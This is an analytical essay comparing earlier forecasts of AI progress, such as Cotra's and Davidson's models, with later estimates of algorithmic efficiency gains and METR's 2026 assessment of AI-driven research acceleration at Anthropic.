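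## How the forecasts compare with the later measurements

Measurements of algorithmic progress disagree too much to establish a true rate against which to check the forecasts. When Anson Ho reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026, their error bars ranged from about 1.1x to 300x a year. With the next year's methods, a training run that occupies a data centre for a year would still take eleven months at the lowest rate, but little more than a day at the highest.

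### What counts as the observed rate

Ho's own estimate is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, but he doesn't hold it firmly.

His estimate covers all of training, while most of the studies he lists mainly cover pre-training. Two statistical studies of language models have a central estimate of 3x a year. He gives a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x for the older one, by Ho and colleagues, which is much wider than the published intervals because it uses updated data. The newer one, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, has an interval of 2x to 40x.

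For post-training, Ho lists only one annual rate, 3x, from Anthropic's safety policy. The company calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning. Multiplying it by 3x for pre-training gives 9x, close to Ho's guess of 10x. He doesn't say he derived his guess this way, and there is almost no evidence for the post-training rate.

Three rates cover most of the reasonable range. The low rate, 1.6x a year, comes from experiments that retrained small models at a fixed size. It falls outside Ho's 80% interval, but it has the advantage that researchers chose the methods and counted the compute themselves. The middle rate is 3x, which most updates of the old forecasts use, and the high rate is Ho's 10x. The table shows how far behind each forecast would have fallen after six years at each rate.

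| Forecast | Halving time | Annual factor | Shortfall if the true rate is 1.6x | Shortfall at 3x | Shortfall at 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, slowest hypothesis | 3.5 years | 1.2x | 5x | 220x | 300,000x |
| Cotra, fastest hypotheses | 2 years | 1.4x | 2x | 90x | 125,000x |
| Davidson, starting rate | 32 months | 1.3x | 3.5x | 150x | 200,000x |
| Tournament superforecasters | 1.6 years | 1.5x | 1.2x | 55x | 75,000x |
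| Direct Approach | 14 months | 1.8x | none (2.3x too fast) | 20x | 26,000x |

Compared with the low rate, no forecast was far off. Cotra's error is smaller than the uncertainty in most of her other inputs, and the superforecasters were almost exactly right. Every forecast was much too slow compared with the middle rate. The Direct Approach came closest because it started from a faster measurement, 2.5x a year in computer vision. If Epoch AI's researchers had not slowed that rate down, their forecast would have been off by a factor of only 3 at the middle rate.

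The high rate of 10x a year is incompatible with every hypothesis in Cotra's model. It produces a millionfold gain in six years, while the largest gain she allowed for the entire century was 100,000-fold.

The tournament's questions don't help to choose between these rates. One was about efficiency at the end of 2030. The other was about efficiency at the end of 2024, but nobody seems to have published an answer, and OpenAI had long since stopped updating its list of records. The superforecasters' spending forecasts are easier to check, and they were far too low. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, which is more than the superforecasters expected for the most expensive training run of 2024.

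### Two updates with different totals

In 2025, John Crox put newer data into Davidson's takeoff model. Effective compute had been growing by about 12x a year, compared with about 2.5x in the original model. With this and one other change, the predicted date when AI could do all the work in the economy moved from 2040 to about 2030.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, relied on Crox's work in his 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, but his totals differ from Crox's. He puts the growth in effective compute at 10.7x a year, where Cotra and Davidson had assumed 3.6x, and the growth in efficiency at 3.0x, where they had assumed 1.3x.

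On the observed side, the two agree about efficiency and differ only about physical compute. Crox has training compute growing by 4x to 5x a year, which gives 12x to 15x when multiplied by 3. Alexander has it growing by 3.6x, which gives 10.8x, or 10.7x before rounding. (The number 3.6 appears twice in his review, once for the observed growth in training compute and once for the assumed growth in effective compute.)

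Crox's assumed total of 2.5x a year and Alexander's of 3.6x probably differ because they describe different periods. Cotra expected spending and the compute a dollar buys to each double every 2.5 years in the long run. With efficiency growth of 1.3x a year, that gives total growth of 2.3x a year, close to Crox's figure. Before 2025, though, she expected spending on the largest run to rise much faster, from about $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025. That gives total growth of a little under 4x a year, close to Alexander's figure.

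The choice affects how much blame the efficiency input deserves. Growth rates multiply, so the fair way to divide an error between them is by logarithms. With Alexander's totals, efficiency accounts for

$$\frac{\ln(3.0/1.3)}{\ln(10.7/3.6)} \approx 77\%$$

of the missing growth. With Crox's totals, the share is 53%. Efficiency was the largest single error either way, but on Crox's numbers Davidson's model underestimated the growth of physical compute nearly as badly.

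### What moved the date to 2030

Alexander writes that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives a date of 2030, but Crox's other change contributed at least as much to that date as the faster growth rates did.

In Davidson's model, a fixed gap of about six orders of magnitude of effective compute separates a system that can do 1% of tasks from one that can do all of them. The share of tasks that today's systems can do therefore determines how much compute full automation requires. Crox estimated that the systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which lowered the requirement from $10^{36}$ FLOP to about $2\times10^{32}$, a factor of 5,000. He acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to support with evidence and thought anything from 1% to 10% was possible.

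| Changes to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and efficiency | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

(The date of about 2030 is an average over faster and slower scenarios.)

Faster growth brought the date forward by five or six years when it was the only change, and by three or four when Crox had already lowered the requirement. Part of that effect comes from physical compute, so the efficiency input alone explains a few years of a shift of more than a decade.

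Alexander also claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. A rough test is possible with one of her six hypotheses, the brain-sized network that learns medium-length tasks. This network requires $3\times10^{34}$ FLOP in 2020 terms, the largest run of 2025 is $4\times10^{26}$ FLOP, and compute doubles every 15 months after that. Cotra capped the total efficiency gain under this hypothesis at 1,000x.

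| Efficiency growth per year | Year the largest run is big enough, with the 1,000x limit | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (Cotra's rate) | 2045 | 2043 |
| 1.7x | 2045 | 2039 |
| 2.23x | 2045 | 2035 |
| 3x | 2045 | 2032 |
| 10x | 2045 | 2027 |

With the limit in place, a faster rate of algorithmic progress doesn't change the forecast date. Even at Cotra's own rate, algorithms reach the limit of a 1,000-fold gain by 2040, and a faster rate only means reaching it sooner, while the date still depends on compute. Alexander's claim holds only if the forecaster also removes the limit. Raising the rate from 1.4x to 3x then brings the date forward by about eleven years, in line with Ho's remark that underestimating software progress may have made Cotra's timeline more than a decade too long. But there is much less evidence for removing the limit than for raising the rate, because nobody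 has measured how far algorithms can eventually improve.

Cotra's model can also produce an early date in more than one way. Kokotajlo got a median of about 2030 by changing only the compute requirement, and Alexander got close to the same year without changing it. At most one of them has found the mistake that mattered most, and the date can't be used to choose between them because 2030 is itself a forecast. The evidence so far supports the narrower conclusion that Cotra's efficiency rate was too low for the systems researchers have since measured.

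### How much of the error was Cotra's adjustment

Cotra began with a measured halving time of 16 months, or 1.68x a year, and then assumed slower progress for a transformative model. Taking 1.3x as her typical rate and 3x as the true one, her adjustment accounts for

$$\frac{\ln 1.68 - \ln 1.3}{\ln 3 - \ln 1.3} = \frac{0.26}{0.84} \approx 31\%$$

of the error. The other 69% was already in the measurement she started from. If she had used the AlexNet result unchanged, she would still have been wrong by a factor of about 30 after six years instead of about 150.

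This division depends heavily on the true rate:

| True rate | Share from the adjustment | Share from the 16-month source |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23x | 48% | 52% |
| 3x | 31% | 69% |
| 10x | 13% | 87% |

The first row uses Gundlach and colleagues' result from experiments on language models, most of which consists of gains that grow with the size of the training run. If progress ran at that rate, Cotra's adjustment added about as much error as the source estimate already had. If the rate was 1.6x, the source estimate was slightly too fast, and Cotra was right to lower it but lowered it too much.

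Alexander attributes the part that came from the source to AlexNet's score being an easier target than the frontier, and says the apparent speed of progress can vary tenfold between the two. This isn't very convincing, because in Erdil and Besiroglu's model of image classifiers, the tenfold difference appears only just below the model's built-in ceiling on accuracy. A better explanation is that the AlexNet series measured small image networks, while the faster estimates come from language models, count gains from better data, and rely on statistical assumptions that may exaggerate the rate.

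### Objections to blaming a single input

Cotra's adjustment was about a transformative task, so a high rate of progress on benchmarks doesn't refute it. Developers can train for benchmarks, but Ho considers this a reason for only slight scepticism about fast rates, because models do generalise to some extent.

Even a forecaster who fully accepts Cotra's argument should, given the later data, replace her 1.3x a year with something between 1.6x and 3.9x. Hadshar thinks Cotra lengthened the halving time by a factor of 1.7, and the same adjustment turns 2.23x a year into 1.6x, 3x into 1.9x, and 10x into 3.9x. Hadshar's own best guess in 2023 was more cautious. In response to Kokotajlo, who had pointed to the nine-month halving time in computer vision, Hadshar shortened Cotra's range to between 1.3 and 2.3 years, or about 1.4x to 1.7x a year.

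Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, raised a more basic objection at the time, that the whole method was unsound. He argued that biological quantities are weak evidence of how much compute AI needs, and that a new paradigm would probably make the calculation obsolete. Alexander replies that no such shift has happened. Scaling laws have mostly held, and he considers the reasoning models of 2024 too small a change to count.

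One critic of the review argued that much of the recent improvement came from letting reasoning models work for longer on each answer, which Cotra's model did not account for. The critic pointed out that earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4. Another commenter defended Cotra, arguing that long answers soon cost more than paying a person, so they can't replace larger training runs for long.

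The dispute is hard to resolve because the term "algorithmic progress" can cover almost any new idea. Most studies count a reasoning model's advantage as a gain in training efficiency, so some of the difference between 3x and 10x a year may come from the kind of change Yudkowsky expected.

The same critic objected to averaging over several hypotheses. Averaging helps if each hypothesis is a reasonable guess, but the largest of Cotra's requirements, the computation done during evolution, consists mostly of calculations in the nervous systems of nematode worms. Alexander answers that the extreme hypotheses cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. This shows that the extremes didn't distort the result, but not that the middle hypothesis is right.

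The last objection is about motives. A commenter suggested that an institution can always get a long report full of equations, and that such reports tend to reach conclusions that don't shock the institution. If so, a faster efficiency rate in 2020 might not have produced an earlier date, because Cotra might have adjusted something else until the answer looked sensible again. She had room to do this, since she described her adjustment as a matter of judgment. Alexander also notes that her smaller errors all pushed the date in the same direction. But she published her inputs so that readers could change them, and in 2022 she moved her median ten years earlier. Nobody can test what she would have done, but the objection is a reason to be careful with any calculation that changes one input and holds the others fixed.

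### Whether the rate is still the same

Most of these forecasts use a constant rate, or one that only changes slowly. It may already have changed twice.

The first change came in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. The timing roughly matches the rise of reasoning models and of reinforcement learning in post-training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, but it finds no acceleration on a fourth. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer, so only part of the speedup is progress in training. The speedup still shows that the rate of progress can jump without AI systems doing the research.

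The second change, if real, is more important for forecasters. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the company's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

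METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, methods and data must account for all of it, and a doubling of overall progress then requires efficiency to grow much more than twice as fast. Suppose capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, training compute grows by a factor $c$ a year throughout, and efficiency used to grow by a factor $f$. If capability growth speeds up by a factor $s$, the new efficiency factor $f'$ satisfies

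$$\ln f' = s\,(\ln c + \ln f) - \ln c$$

With $c = 5$ and $f = 3$, the range of published speed-ups gives these rates:

| Speed-up in capability growth | Implied efficiency growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1.1x | 4x |
| 1.4x | 9x |
| 1.9x | 34x |
| 2.9x | 500x |

The first two rates are well inside Ho's interval of 2x to 50x, and 34x is near its upper end. Even 34x a year would be extraordinary if it lasted, and the 500x in the bottom row is far outside the interval and hard to believe as a rate of scientific discovery. More likely, the index overstates the general improvement, or its points no longer correspond to effective compute as this formula requires.

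All four speed-ups come from METR's assessment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates run from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and that including models from other companies lowers the speed-up to 1.4x. The 1.4x figure may be better for a timeline model, because such a model covers the whole field. METR says that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look faster by comparison. It also warns that the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated real-world effects.

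Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The acceleration is also clearest in models that the company has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, using only public models, one could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the trend. Anthropic's analysis put Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos, back on the older trend line. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it had no obvious reason to look for one.

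METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports, and gives other causes a larger part in late 2025. The public evidence for this attribution is thin. In informal polls, staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

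Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect of AI coding tools from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that the tools must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a large assumption about machine-written code, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

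*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She estimates that doubling the growth of capabilities requires efficiency gains to arrive two to three times as fast. She assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for experiments contribute equally to those gains, so progress grows only with the square root of labour, and speeding it up two to three times would take four to nine times as much labour. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises this to about ten times by now.

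The result is close to the 12x that staff reported, and she finds the agreement surprisingly good. The agreement is only limited support, because METR had discounted the staff reports and other assumptions could easily halve or double her own figure. Still, she made the best-known slow forecast, and she now thinks that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Algorithmic progress, the input she spent the least time on in 2020, drives that extrapolation.

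Her argument about easy ideas also suggests why the faster rate might not last. If each new gain takes more work than the one before, AI's help has to keep growing to hold progress at its new speed. METR saw no serious bottleneck for the next twelve months, but it is not confident about this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised the company's own analysis within weeks. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported from tests of public models that the abilities useful for AI research were also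 becoming harder to measure.

In models where research drives progress, the return on research is a number, $r$, such that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by $2^r$. If $r$ is above 1, AI systems that do the research can in principle keep accelerating progress without more compute, and if it is below 1, the acceleration dies out. Ho reports that existing estimates of $r$ lie on both sides of 1. They are generally based on the assumption that efficiency grew by 3x a year. If efficiency instead grew by 10x a year while research effort grew as recorded, $r$ should be about twice as high ($\ln 10/\ln 3 \approx 2.1$).

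However, these estimates attribute all of the gains to research. If much of the improvement came from running a few old inventions at ever larger scale, the true return to research is lower, and progress would slow whenever training runs stopped growing. Ho finds this second correction more persuasive. After weighing both, he considers a self-sustaining acceleration less likely than before, and gives about a 15% chance to anything as extreme as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year.
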